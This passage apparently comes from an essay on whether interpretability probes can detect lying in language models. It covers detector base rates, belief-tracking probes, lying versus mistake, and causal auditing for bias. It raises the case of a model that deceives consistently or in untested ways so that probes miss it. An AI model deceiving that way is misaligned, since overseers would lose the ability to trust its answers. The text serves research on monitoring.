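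A signal can be better than chance and still be of little use. Suppose a company checks 10,000 replies, of which 10 are lies, with a detector that correctly classifies 82% of lies and 82% of honest replies. It will flag about 8 lies and 1,800 honest replies, so fewer than one in 200 flagged replies will be a lie. This might be acceptable for choosing replies to examine more closely, but not for shutting a system down. Knowing what the probe represents wouldn't change these numbers.

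Content matters more when we have no labelled examples of the behaviour we fear. As with the "deception" direction, a probe's good record on known cases doesn't let a developer infer that a new model isn't deceiving anyone in untested ways when the probe detects nothing. That inference would be much safer if the probe tracked whatever the model takes to be true, because any lie would then involve a mismatch between that state and what the model says. Content matters for the same reason when we want to know a model's view on a question that people haven't settled.

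Distinguishing a lie from a mistake also requires the stronger claim. A model that says an unsafe medicine is safe may be lying or mistaken, and the two problems have different remedies. Williams and colleagues say philosophers could help answer whether advanced models have the cognitive states needed for lying. The behavioural definition avoids this question by using the model's other answers as a substitute for belief. That works for simple facts under explicit instructions, but a model that deceived consistently would never give the correct answer for comparison.

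Other uses need a causal claim but perhaps not a claim about belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job applicants and justifies its recommendations. To find out whether an applicant's race affected a recommendation, an auditor could change the state that carries information about race, leave the others alone, and see whether the recommendation changes. The auditor needs to know what the state carries and that the model uses it, but not whether the model believes anything about race. Finding out whether an AI system plans to harm someone is harder, because the auditor must distinguish a goal from a prediction or a supposition with the same content, which even a perfect truth probe can't do.
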